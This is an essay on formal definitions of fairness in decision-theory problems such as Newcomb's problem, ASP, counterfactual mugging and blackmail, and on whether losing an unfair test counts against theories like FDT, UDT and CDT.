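People disagree about ASP partly because they differ over what a payoff may depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares would like a simple formal criterion of fairness, and other researchers have proposed several. All the proposals let a payoff depend on what an agent does but not on its algorithm. Defining what an agent does is harder, because Omega may respond to an act, to the probabilities behind it, or to a choice the agent would have made in a situation that never arises.

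### Payoffs as a function of actions

The simplest definition treats a fair environment as a function that takes the actions of all N players and returns their payoffs:

E(x₁, …, x_N) = (X₁, …, X_N)

The function depends on nothing else about the players. Newcomb's problem fits this definition if Omega never makes mistakes, because taking one box always pays $1,000,000 and taking both always pays $1,000. If Omega has the same 1% error rate for every player, the function can return a probability for each payoff instead of a fixed sum.

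A definition of fairness that requires the payoff to depend only on the act is harder to apply to agents that randomise. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent once, with fresh coin tosses. An agent that always takes one box finds it full every time and gets $1,000,000. An agent that takes one box half the time finds it full on only half of those occasions, so it averages $500,000 for the same act. The payoff then depends on more than the act, although Omega uses the same method on everyone.

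The definition can also classify an unfair problem as fair. If we count Omega as a second player who either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, the function is the usual table of four payoffs. That table is the same even if Omega leaves the box empty for TDT agents and fills it for everyone else. The unfairness is in how Omega chooses its action, which the function leaves out.

### Four cases to get right

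A participant in the forum discussions who had noticed this gap listed cases that a good definition should classify correctly.

| Problem | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, or one with 1% random error | Fair |
| Omega fills the box if it predicts that the player will consciously endorse one-boxing, whatever the player will actually do | Unfair |
| A Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players respond to what the other would do in this game and in other fair games | Fair |
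| A Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players respond to what the other would do in an unfair game | Unfair |

In the second case, a player who endorses one-boxing but misunderstands the instructions and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Someone who takes both boxes on purpose gets $1,000 for the same act.

The third case allows for programs such as PrudentBot, which cooperates with a player only if it can deduce that the player will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second requirement lets PrudentBot exploit players who cooperate with everybody. PrudentBot responds to how a player would behave in a different game, but that game is also fair.

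The last case closes a loophole by covering indirect prejudice. BlueEyedBot tries to cooperate only with players who have blue eyes, so a game against it is unfair. MetaBlueEyedBot tries to cooperate only with players who would predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot, so it brings in the same prejudice without checking eye color itself.

The participant then proposed defining a fair agent as one that chooses the probabilities of its actions based only on its beliefs about how agents would fare in fair environments. Any agents it considers who aren't in the current game must also be fair. A fair problem would then be a fair environment with one designated player and fair agents in all the other roles.

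This definition is circular because it explains fair agents in terms of other fair agents. The participant suggested ranking agents by how many environments they can reason about, and letting each agent consider only outsiders of lower rank. That would remove the circularity, but it might exclude some interesting agents. The definition also doesn't restrict what an agent may believe. A prejudiced program could assume that brown-eyed players always defect, and respond to this belief as a fair agent would. The participant wasn't sure that the definition excluded MetaBlueEyedBot in every case.

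If Omega may respond to an agent's behaviour in other fair problems, PrudentBot can count as fair, but apparently so can the game that pays BestDecisionAgent less because of its conduct in an earlier test. No theory can then be best on every fair problem, so anyone who hopes to find such a theory has to exclude PrudentBot, even though its behaviour seems reasonable.

### Equal knowledge at the start

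Another participant proposed a definition with three conditions:

1. What the agent knows at the start doesn't depend on its source code.
2. Given the agent's decisions, the final result doesn't depend on its source code.
3. If the problem has several steps, then given the agent's decisions so far, what it knows and any results it can see don't depend on its source code.

The first condition targets drnickbone's Problem 1, in which Omega fills the opaque box if a simulated TDT agent takes only that box. The participant thought this problem was unfair because the agents don't start with the same knowledge, but also wondered whether the second condition might be enough, since a TDT agent that took both boxes wouldn't get the million. However, a TDT agent never takes both, so it wasn't clear that the comparison meant anything.

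The first condition is hard to apply because it requires deciding what an agent knows. Every agent in Problem 1 hears the same announcement, so if knowledge means only what the agent has been told, Problem 1 meets the condition. The condition excludes Problem 1 only if knowledge also includes what the agent can work out from the announcement, such as that Omega simulated the agent's own algorithm.

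But agents with faster computers can work out more. If two agents are given the same description of ASP, one may calculate the prediction before it chooses while the other runs out of time. The same is true of factoring a very long number, the problem from the first section that seemed fair but hard. If unequal knowledge of this kind makes a problem unfair, nearly every problem that rewards calculation is unfair. The condition would therefore exclude most of the cases in which the question of unequal computing power comes up.

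### Problems drawn as trees

Slepnev described three classes of problem that leave no room for prejudice against an algorithm, rather than a test that could be applied to any problem. He considers the three classes basically equivalent.

The problems in the first class are single-player games drawn as trees. At each branching point, either the player chooses the next branch or it is selected at random with fixed probabilities. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff. If the player can't tell some decision points apart, they must choose each action with the same probability at all of them. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected payoff.

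To draw Newcomb's problem this way, we treat Omega's simulation as an extra decision by the player:

1. The simulated player chooses one box or both.
2. Chance reverses the prediction 1% of the time.
3. The real player chooses, without being able to tell this decision from the simulated one.

If the player takes one box with probability p at both points, its expected winnings in dollars are

11,000 + 979,000p

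It does best with p = 1, which gives the familiar $990,000.

The same method handles counterfactual mugging, which Vanessa Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the player $1,000,000, but only if the player would have handed over the $100 after heads. CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they see heads, because paying then gains them nothing. Over the whole tree, paying is worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100, or $499,950, while refusing is worth nothing. UDT recommends the best strategy for the whole tree, so a UDT agent pays.

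Some people object to drawing a simulation as a decision by the player, because it raises confusing questions about what the player observes. Trees can't represent ASP, because a player in a tree learns something only by reaching a new point, while the agent in ASP learns the prediction by calculating, without moving to a new point. Abram Demski thinks UDT breaks down on the same problems that Slepnev's trees can't represent, such as ASP.

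### One oracle for everyone

The second class consists of computer programs that can consult a halting oracle, which can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev treats the whole problem as one program, the universe, which contains the agent as a part. The agent can read the source code of both. It also has a formal system for proving things, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), and uses the oracle to find out what the system can prove. It decides as follows:

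1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it looks for a provable statement of the form "if I do this, I get that much".
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

The first step prevents a self-fulfilling proof, though it looks perverse. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the agent could prove in advance that it would take both boxes. It could then also prove that if it took one box it would get nothing, because the premise is false. It would prefer $1,000 to nothing and take both boxes, which would make the original proof correct. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls such conditionals spurious counterfactuals and studies UDT agents that choose badly because they know too much about themselves.

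If there were a proof that the agent won't take some action, the rule in the first step would make the agent take that action, so a system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from the universe's code that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. It can't prove any other payoff for either act, because proofs of two different payoffs for the same act would together prove that the agent won't take that act. So it takes one box.

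The oracle removes differences in computing power because neither side has a deadline. Omega can't be too slow to predict the agent, and the agent can't search for longer than Omega. The formal system also can't trace the oracle's answers, so the agent can't prove what is in the box before it chooses. In ASP, knowing this makes the agent take both boxes. Both sides have to use the same kind of oracle, though, because giving one side a stronger oracle would bring the inequality back, as it does in the version of ASP with second-level oracles.

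In this model, if the formal system proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. Otherwise, Slepnev instructs it to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". This is a different sense of "unfair", because a universe may treat everyone alike and still be too hard for the formal system. One reader suggested assigning zero to any action without a provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal, because such universes often come from games between players with different payoffs, for which he had no good solution.

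### Running an agent and proving things about it

The third class replaces programs with formulas in provability logic, a branch of logic with a symbol □ for "PA proves that". *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate a universe program and its agent into such formulas. If P(a) describes what happens when the agent's action is a, the problem is fair when PA can prove

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

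This says that if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, which compares UDT with a given rival, builds on an earlier theorem about fair problems, where each action leads to one particular outcome, whoever takes it. If UDT's axioms include a list of which outcome each action leads to, UDT can prove which action is best and take it. According to a later comment, the list isn't needed, because a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic can replace it in any fair problem.

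Some problems built to defeat one theory still count as fair under this definition. In one, Omega pays less to anyone who acts as a follower of that theory would. This problem is fair by the definition because two agents that take the same action always get the same sum.

Whether the problem is fair also depends on how Omega makes its prediction. It is fair if Omega runs the agent, but it may not be if Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do. For example, suppose there are two universes, each with a left button and a right button. The first awards a prize if PA proves that the agent presses left, and the second if PA proves that it presses right. An agent that always presses left wins in the first universe and one that always presses right wins in the second, but no decision theory in this class wins in both.

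A theory could win in both universes only if its agent pressed different buttons in them and PA proved that it did. The agent decides by checking what PA can prove. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would get the same answers in both universes and press the same button. So if PA proved that the agent presses different buttons, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

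In these universes, an agent gets the prize for being easy to reason about as well as for pressing the right button, so they require more of an agent than they seem to. The predictor in ASP rewards agents in the same way.

### Why ordinary programs are harder

Slepnev couldn't find a similar class for ordinary programs and described finding one as an open problem. Without an oracle, the agent has to stop searching for proofs at some point. In his earlier formal version of UDT, the programmer set a limit on proof length. The description of the universe doesn't determine what that limit should be, and an agent's result can depend on it. If the agent searches without a limit, it may find a spurious counterfactual first and act on it.

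A reader proposed telling spurious statements from genuine ones by the length of their proofs. For example, "if I take one box, I get nothing" would be spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that the agent won't take one box. Slepnev replied that he could make this criterion fail by altering the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others. An argument that the agent behaves well would then have to depend on the order in which the agent finds proofs. Another suggestion was to assume a tiny chance that each agent acts at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev said that this works only if all copies of the agent act at random together, which isn't realistic in problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

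### Rewards that depend on the policy

A standard model in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, is the Markov decision process. In each round, the agent's state and action determine the probabilities of its reward and next state. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues changed the model so that the reward and next state can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action in each state. They call the result a Newcomblike decision process.

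Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is well known to be careful. Other drivers may cut it off because they expect it to give way. If the car drove carefully only today, it would have fewer accidents and lose little time, but with a policy of always driving carefully it would lose more time. Their model works as a definition of fairness, although they don't offer it as one, because two agents with the same policy face the same prospects whatever their algorithms.

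In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. Omega fills the opaque box with the same probability p that the agent takes only that box. The average rewards are:

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| In rounds when the agent takes one box | 10p |
| In rounds when it takes both | 10p + 5 |
| Over all rounds | 5 + 5p |

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10 a round.

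Bell and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each action from experience, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. They proved that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, the final policy is ratifiable. In a ratifiable policy, every action the agent might take is at least as good as any alternative, given how Omega responds to that policy.

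Always taking one box isn't ratifiable. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time earns an average of 9.9 when it takes one box and 14.9 when it takes both, so its estimates favour taking both, and it shifts towards doing so. The only policy it can settle on is always taking both boxes, which earns 5.

The result would be different if Omega predicted each choice directly, with a fixed accuracy of 99%. Taking one box would then average 9.9 and taking both 5.1, so the same kind of agent would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. Both versions treat agents impartially, so a standard learning method won't necessarily do well on a fair problem.

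In Death in Damascus, choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But some learners can't settle on it, because they always give nearly all the probability to whichever city currently looks better.

The model also depends on how much the opponent can compute. Bell and colleagues observe that a program can make pseudorandom choices while an opponent with its source code can still predict the probabilities. A much stronger opponent could predict the choices themselves. Death, for example, can predict the choices of travellers who use pseudorandom numbers, but not of those who toss a truly random coin. Both groups choose each city with probability one half, so the outcome no longer depends only on the policy, unless we say that the policy of the travellers using pseudorandom numbers was never random.

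### Choices in situations that never occur

Kosoy and Alex Appel designed infra-Bayesianism, a method of reasoning for agents in environments too complex for them to model exactly. In her interview, Kosoy said that an environment containing a predictor is always too complex in this way, because an agent can't fully predict something that is predicting it.

An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. If the world is a sequence of bits, a hypothesis might set every second bit to 0 and not constrain the rest. The agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. *Belief functions and decision theory* formalises this with functions that assign to each policy a set of generalised probability distributions over what might happen.

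In Newcomb's problem, the agent assumes that Omega could predict anything, but that it will get an infinite reward if the prediction is false. A false prediction is therefore never the worst case, so the agent plans as though Omega will be right. Taking one box then guarantees $1,000,000, and taking both guarantees only $1,000. A perfect predictor never makes a false prediction, so nothing the agent sees can contradict its strange assumption. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version, in which the hypothesis rules out false predictions.

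This works only if a false prediction could be exposed. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box if it were full. Omega might wrongly predict that an agent with exactly that policy would take both, and leave the large box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing shows that Omega was wrong. In the worst case the agent gets $1,000, the same as if it had planned to take both, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy.

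Kosoy and Appel's condition, called pseudocausality, excludes such problems. It requires that an agent's choices in situations that occur with probability zero have no effect on what happens. Kosoy described it as a fairness condition, comparable to Yudkowsky's requirement that payoffs depend on decisions. The environment may still punish an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done if a coin had landed differently. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because the coin could have landed either way. Kosoy said that if an agent repeatedly faces a problem that meets the condition, its payoff converges to that of the policy UDT recommends, provided the agent starts with the relevant hypothesis among those it considers.

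By this standard, Parfit's stranded man is in an unfair situation if the driver never misjudges whether he will pay. A man who wouldn't pay is never taken home, so he suffers for a choice he never gets to make. This is a difficulty for the standard, because Yudkowsky used this case to argue that problems of this type matter in real life.

A little noise solves the problem. If the large transparent box is sometimes full by accident, however rarely, the agent can show that Omega was wrong about it, and the worst case is again one in which Omega predicts correctly. Likewise, a driver who occasionally rescues the wrong person would make Parfit's case fair. Kosoy also considered making the agent act at random now and then, as learning programs often do, but she found this "a little hacky" and knew of no deep justification for it. I think the condition is less restrictive than it looks, because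 it excludes perfect predictors and real ones make mistakes.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles problems with few possible outcomes, in which one round doesn't change the situation in the next. As a check, they gave it a single precise hypothesis in four simple gambling problems, and its choices and losses exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

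In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy a, between 50% and 100%. On average, one-boxing earns 10a dollars and two-boxing earns 11 − 10a dollars, so one-boxing is better when a is above 55%. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested, with results averaged over 1,000 rounds. It also found the best policy in Death in Damascus.

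The Newcomb experiment shows that the method gives the right answer when the agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An EDT agent would also have taken one box, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. None of the experiments included a choice in a situation that never occurs, so they don't test the fairness condition.

Two other experiments tested planning for the worst case. In one, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change these probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. Its worst possible loss was smaller than that of the Bayesian agents in the comparison, but those agents started out certain of one extreme case. A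 Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also have chosen the second machine.

In the other experiment, one machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine could also cost the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents began with an estimate of how common risky worlds were, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse kind of world. The last column gives the median shortfall compared with an agent that knew everything about its world.

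| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A cautious agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that had badly misjudged the danger, and the same as one that had judged it correctly. Caution hurt when the world was mostly safe. Always planning for the worst prepares an agent well for a hostile Omega, but the agent earns less than it could when there isn't one.

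### Five cases compared

The table applies each definition to five problems: Newcomb's problem with a 1% error rate for everyone, the Omega who discriminates against TDT, drnickbone's ten-box Problem 2, the diagonal opponent in the guessing game, and the single-round version of ASP. I worked out the verdicts marked with an asterisk by applying the definition. The rest come from people who proposed or discussed the definitions.

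| What the payoff may depend on | Newcomb, 1% error | Discrimination | Problem 2 | Diagonal opponent | ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Fair | Unfair* | Fair | Fair if nobody randomises* | Unfair |
| The act, with fair agents in all other roles | Fair | Unfair* | Fair* | Fair* | Unclear* |
| The act, with equal knowledge at the start | Fair* | Unfair* | Unfair* | Fair* | Unfair* |
| The act, in one of Slepnev's classes | Fair* | Unfair* | Fair in a version without randomising | Fair* | In none of the classes |
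| The policy | Fair | Unfair* | Fair* | Fair if the opponent knows only the policy | Unfair* |
| The policy, in situations that can occur | Fair* | Unfair* | Fair* | Fair* | Unfair* |

ASP is unclear in the second row because that definition doesn't restrict what the predictor may believe about an agent whose reasoning it can't follow. Problem 2 fails only the definition in the third row, and it fails there because a TDT agent knows that Omega simulated the agent's own algorithm.

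As the last two columns show, no definition excludes the diagonal opponent outright, even though it has enough computing power to beat every agent that doesn't randomise. Most of them do exclude ASP, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An opponent that can follow an agent's reasoning to the end can respond to exactly what the agent will do. A slower one has to guess what some agents will do from the way they reason, so two agents that do the same thing can get different payoffs. These definitions can therefore exclude opponents that are too slow to work out what an agent will do, but they do almost nothing to exclude those fast enough to beat it.

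## Does an unfair test count against a theory?

Showing that a test is unfair doesn't settle whether losing it counts against a theory. Defenders of FDT usually say that such a loss shows nothing. Wei Dai would rather drop the distinction between fair and unfair problems and look for a theory that does well on the problems agents will face. Many philosophers think both sides are wrong to measure an agent's rationality by its earnings.

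### Losses that were certain in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the test in which Omega pays people for choosing alphabetically, because anyone could invent a similar test against any theory. Defenders of FDT recently gave the same answer to a critic who imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT.

Probability theory supports them up to a point. A loss is evidence that a theory is bad only if bad theories are likelier to suffer it than good ones, so its strength depends on the ratio

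P(loss, if the theory is bad) / P(loss, if the theory is good)

If Omega punishes a theory's followers whatever they do, the probability that they lose is 1 whether the theory is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the loss should not change our opinion of the theory.

But this reasoning doesn't divide problems the way definitions of fairness do. Most proposed definitions class ASP as unfair, yet an agent that stops calculating in time can get the million, so losing is evidence about how an agent reasons. The same definitions mostly class the diagonal opponent as fair, although it beats every agent that doesn't randomise, good or bad. Whether a loss counts against a theory therefore depends more on whether the loss was certain in advance than on whether the test was fair.

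The argument also proves only that every theory loses in some case. Theories can still differ in how much they lose. In the guessing game, for example, agents lose different amounts when the opponent charges for each coin toss.

### The problems that agents will meet

Dai made his case in an online discussion of ASP with Chris Leong. Dai thought a theory could handle ASP without doing worse on other problems, and he had an idea for one, UDT2, though it was less elegant than he had hoped. So he saw little use in a class of fair problems that excludes ASP, except perhaps for describing the technical properties of particular theories. He thought researchers should look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that we, or our AI systems, can expect to face.

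Leong suspected that a theory that did well on problems like ASP would do badly on others. Dai replied that two theories could be combined if one did well on problems like ASP and the other did well on the rest. A third theory could work out which kind of problem it faces and apply whichever of the two suits that problem, so it would do well on both kinds.

How well the combined theory works depends on how reliably the agent can tell the two kinds of problem apart. Suppose the ASP specialist scores 100 on problems like ASP and 40 on others, while its rival scores 20 on problems like ASP and 100 on others. If half of all problems are like ASP, the combined theory beats both as long as the agent identifies the problem correctly more than 57% of the time. If only a tenth are like ASP, the agent has to be right more than 87% of the time for the combined theory to beat the rival.

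The predictor in ASP responds to the whole agent, including the part that identifies the problem. Suppose the predictor can follow 10,000 steps of the agent's reasoning. It can see which theory the agent will use if the agent needs 1,000 steps to recognise ASP, but it has to guess if the agent needs 50,000. Dai's argument therefore works for problems that are easy to recognise, but Leong's doubt is reasonable for the others.

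Leong also defended studying fairness classes for their own sake. He said one class of fair problems had led to CDT and another to TDT, and he regarded this work as separate from designing practical algorithms for an unfair world. But he was already moving towards Dai's view. In a proposal he had drafted, he counted some rewards for an algorithm's inner workings as fair and chose between theories roughly as Dai described.

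Dai's approach weights each kind of problem by how often agents will meet it, and nobody has a good estimate of those frequencies. As with the choice of programming language in AIXI, a convenient choice of weights could make almost any policy look excellent. Rough estimates are still useful. An Omega who punishes agents for using one particular theory deserves little weight unless somebody has a motive to behave like that. Negotiators who have only a general idea of how the other side thinks deserve much more, because they are common.

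### When it pays to be irrational

Dai's approach still judges a theory by what its followers earn. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly tied rationality to earnings when he argued that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be advantageous. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become disposed to treat similar people morally, because this disposition brings the highest utility anyone can get in practice from dealing with them. Second, once people have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

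Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the second step. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

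Parfit thinks it would be irrational to refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational, but later changed his view. Parfit considers three versions of it:

1. It is rational to act on a disposition that people acquired because they reasonably expected it to make their lives better. The islander should therefore ignore the threat and die.
2. They must also still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives better. Parfit now supposes that ignoring threats once saved the islander's life. The disposition has been worth having overall, so he should still die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.
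3. They must have reason to believe that having the disposition is making their lives better now. The islander may now hand over the coconut. But people may also break a promise secretly once they have received the benefits of the agreement, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and knows that threats will no longer work. While the drug lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, since it removed the robber's reason to threaten him. Burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, yet on Gauthier's view it is rational because it results from a useful disposition.

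The drug protects the man by making him worse at reasoning, so his case resembles the games in which a weaker player gets more than a stronger one. But it is a poor objection to FDT, because the robber reacts to the drug and would leave whether or not the man burned anything. FDT therefore has no reason to recommend burning anything. The coconut case is harder for FDT, because the threats in it depend on how the victim would respond to them.

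Parfit also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had defended his theory by arguing that, under the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should believe his theory instead, because believing it would be better for them. Kagan replied that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its advice is irrelevant.

The same reply weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a CDT agent who expected to face predictors would choose to become an agent like Gloria. If CDT is true, Gloria's way of deciding may be useful without being rational, and if CDT is false, its recommendation to become like her proves little. But someone deciding what sort of agent to become can still use the argument, because CDT and its rivals give the same answer to that question.

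### Counting the cost of blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz applies Parfit's distinction between useful dispositions and rational acts to a case of blackmail. A blackmailer whose predictions are very reliable but fallible threatens people she expects to pay. FDT recommends refusing, because she would probably have left them alone if she had expected them to refuse. Schwarz says this is irrelevant to someone already facing the threat.

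Suppose silence costs $10,000, exposure costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only one in 1,000 of those who would refuse.

| | Average loss for everyone of this type | Average loss for those she threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Would refuse | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

People who refuse do ten times better in one column and a hundred times worse in the other. In Schwarz's version, buying the blackmailer's silence costs only $1. If exposure still costs $1,000,000, refusing does better than paying in the first column only if the blackmailer mistakenly blackmails fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

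Schwarz accepts that the first column matters to an engineer who wants to build a successful agent. But he argues that FDT might lose even then, because somebody might punish its followers by giving them worse options than CDT agents get. A commenter replied that this can't count against FDT, since someone could punish the followers of any theory. That is a good reply if we are ranking theories, but it doesn't help the engineer, who would be foolish to build an FDT agent where people punish FDT agents.

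Schwarz gives another case, in which no one is hostile. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So he should have the child according to FDT, but not according to CDT.

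The case works much like Problem 1, with the father in place of the simulated agent. A CDT agent whose father followed FDT benefits from his father's choice without making the sacrifice himself. If his father had followed CDT, the son would probably not exist. The commenter objected that a family of FDT agents would need an endless line of ancestors who had all made the same choice. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that the father's reasoning was likely to match the son's.

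Schwarz didn't think average success across a population of selfish agents was an adequate test of a theory. He thought it somewhat more adequate to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he admitted he couldn't prove this. Selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on that test.

Schwarz also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying her will refuse, and if she knows this, she will leave it alone. So an engineer can notice that agents who refuse do well without having to conclude that agents should run FDT.

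### The right act and the best agent

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle what they are measuring. Sometimes they ask how much FDT agents get, sometimes how a theory does on average if an agent faces the same dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes how well theories do in practice. MacAskill thinks they mostly want the best procedure for an agent to use over its lifetime, whereas CDT and EDT are theories about which act is right. A similar distinction exists in chess, where checkmate defines winning but a player who thinks only about that definition will play badly.

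Which decision procedure is best depends on the world. MacAskill says he would hope his daughter followed anything except FDT in a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake. He adds that the best procedure for a human isn't any of these decision theories. People can't do the calculations in their heads, so they use rough rules that need much less computing.

MacAskill tests the theories on acts with a case he calls Bomb. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box. If she had expected the left, there would be no bomb. FDT says to take the left box. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle every theory should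 respect, which is that anyone who is certain what each option will give her should take the best one.

Abram Demski replied that UDT judges a policy by its expected value before the agent learns anything. A person whose policy is to take the left box even when it holds a bomb has about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning, and otherwise saves $100. By that measure the policy is worth having unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. He thought that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite account of how agents come to face it, and should judge them by how they do over that whole process.

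Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the person in the predictor's simulation saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, she would have taken the left box, so a real person who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. UDT then recommends the right box, as CDT and EDT do.

MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier beliefs leads to silly results. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found that she prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can say what to choose in response to each discovery. Before she has tasted either, the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, but Demski's measure won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the boxes in front of the chooser matter.

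MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to kinds of agent. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even if it is better to be a person who cooperates. This view agrees with Parfit's, and it lets a defender of CDT accept most of the evidence about earnings without changing her view about which acts are rational.

### Does the measure decide the winner?

Caspar Oesterheld drew a more general conclusion from disputes like these. He said that decision theorists have no agreed measure for comparing theories, even on a single problem, and that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory. Plausible measures correspond closely to plausible theories:

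| Measure of success | Theory it favours |
|---|---|
| The average result of people who perform an act | EDT |
| The difference an act makes when everything it doesn't cause stays the same | CDT |
| The average result of a policy, judged before the agent learns anything | UDT |

In an essay written with a coauthor, Clifton similarly argues that "winning" gives very little guidance about which theory to follow.

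This difficulty remains if we count only fair problems. Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means that the behaviour makes a difference to the outcome, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does better on many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

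Oesterheld's point is right about disputes between the theories in the table, but a test can also show that a theory fails by its own measure. UDT ranks policies by what they earn on average, and in ASP the UDT agent that simulates the predictor earns far less than a policy of one-boxing would. This is a failure whether or not one accepts CDT's measure or EDT's, and even if ASP is unfair.

### A rock that demands nine dollars

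The post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* challenges logical decision theories (LDT) with a game in which two players each demand part of $10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $10. The game differs from Dai's only in that each player must demand at least $1.

When two LDT agents play, they can average at most $5 each, because their positions are identical and they have only $10 to share. If one of them is replaced by a rock with "$9" painted on it, the other agent sees that the rock won't change its demand, so it asks for $1 and the rock gets $9. A player can't get the same result by turning itself into a rock or by building a robot that always demands $9, because the LDT opponent can tell that somebody chose that demand to exploit it and refuses to settle for $1.

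The post extends this to any agent X:

- If X always asks for $1 against the rock, let X be the opponent. The rock gets $9 from it, while another copy of X averages at most $5.
- If X sometimes asks for more than $1 against the rock, let the rock be the opponent. X gets nothing on those occasions, so it averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

A defender of LDT pointed to a solution in which the agent gives in to unfair demands only some of the time. If it accepts a demand for $9 55% of the time, whoever makes that demand averages $4.95, slightly less than an equal split, so nobody gains by becoming a rock. But this agent averages only 55 cents against a real rock, so it does worse than the $1 rock in the second case.

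The defender also called the original game unfair, because a natural rock and a robot built to imitate it make the same demand, but the rock gets $9 and the robot gets nothing. The post's author replied that the LDT agent is what makes this game unfair. If games against LDT agents don't count as fair, the claim that LDT is best on fair problems is a weak one, because it leaves out every game against another LDT agent.

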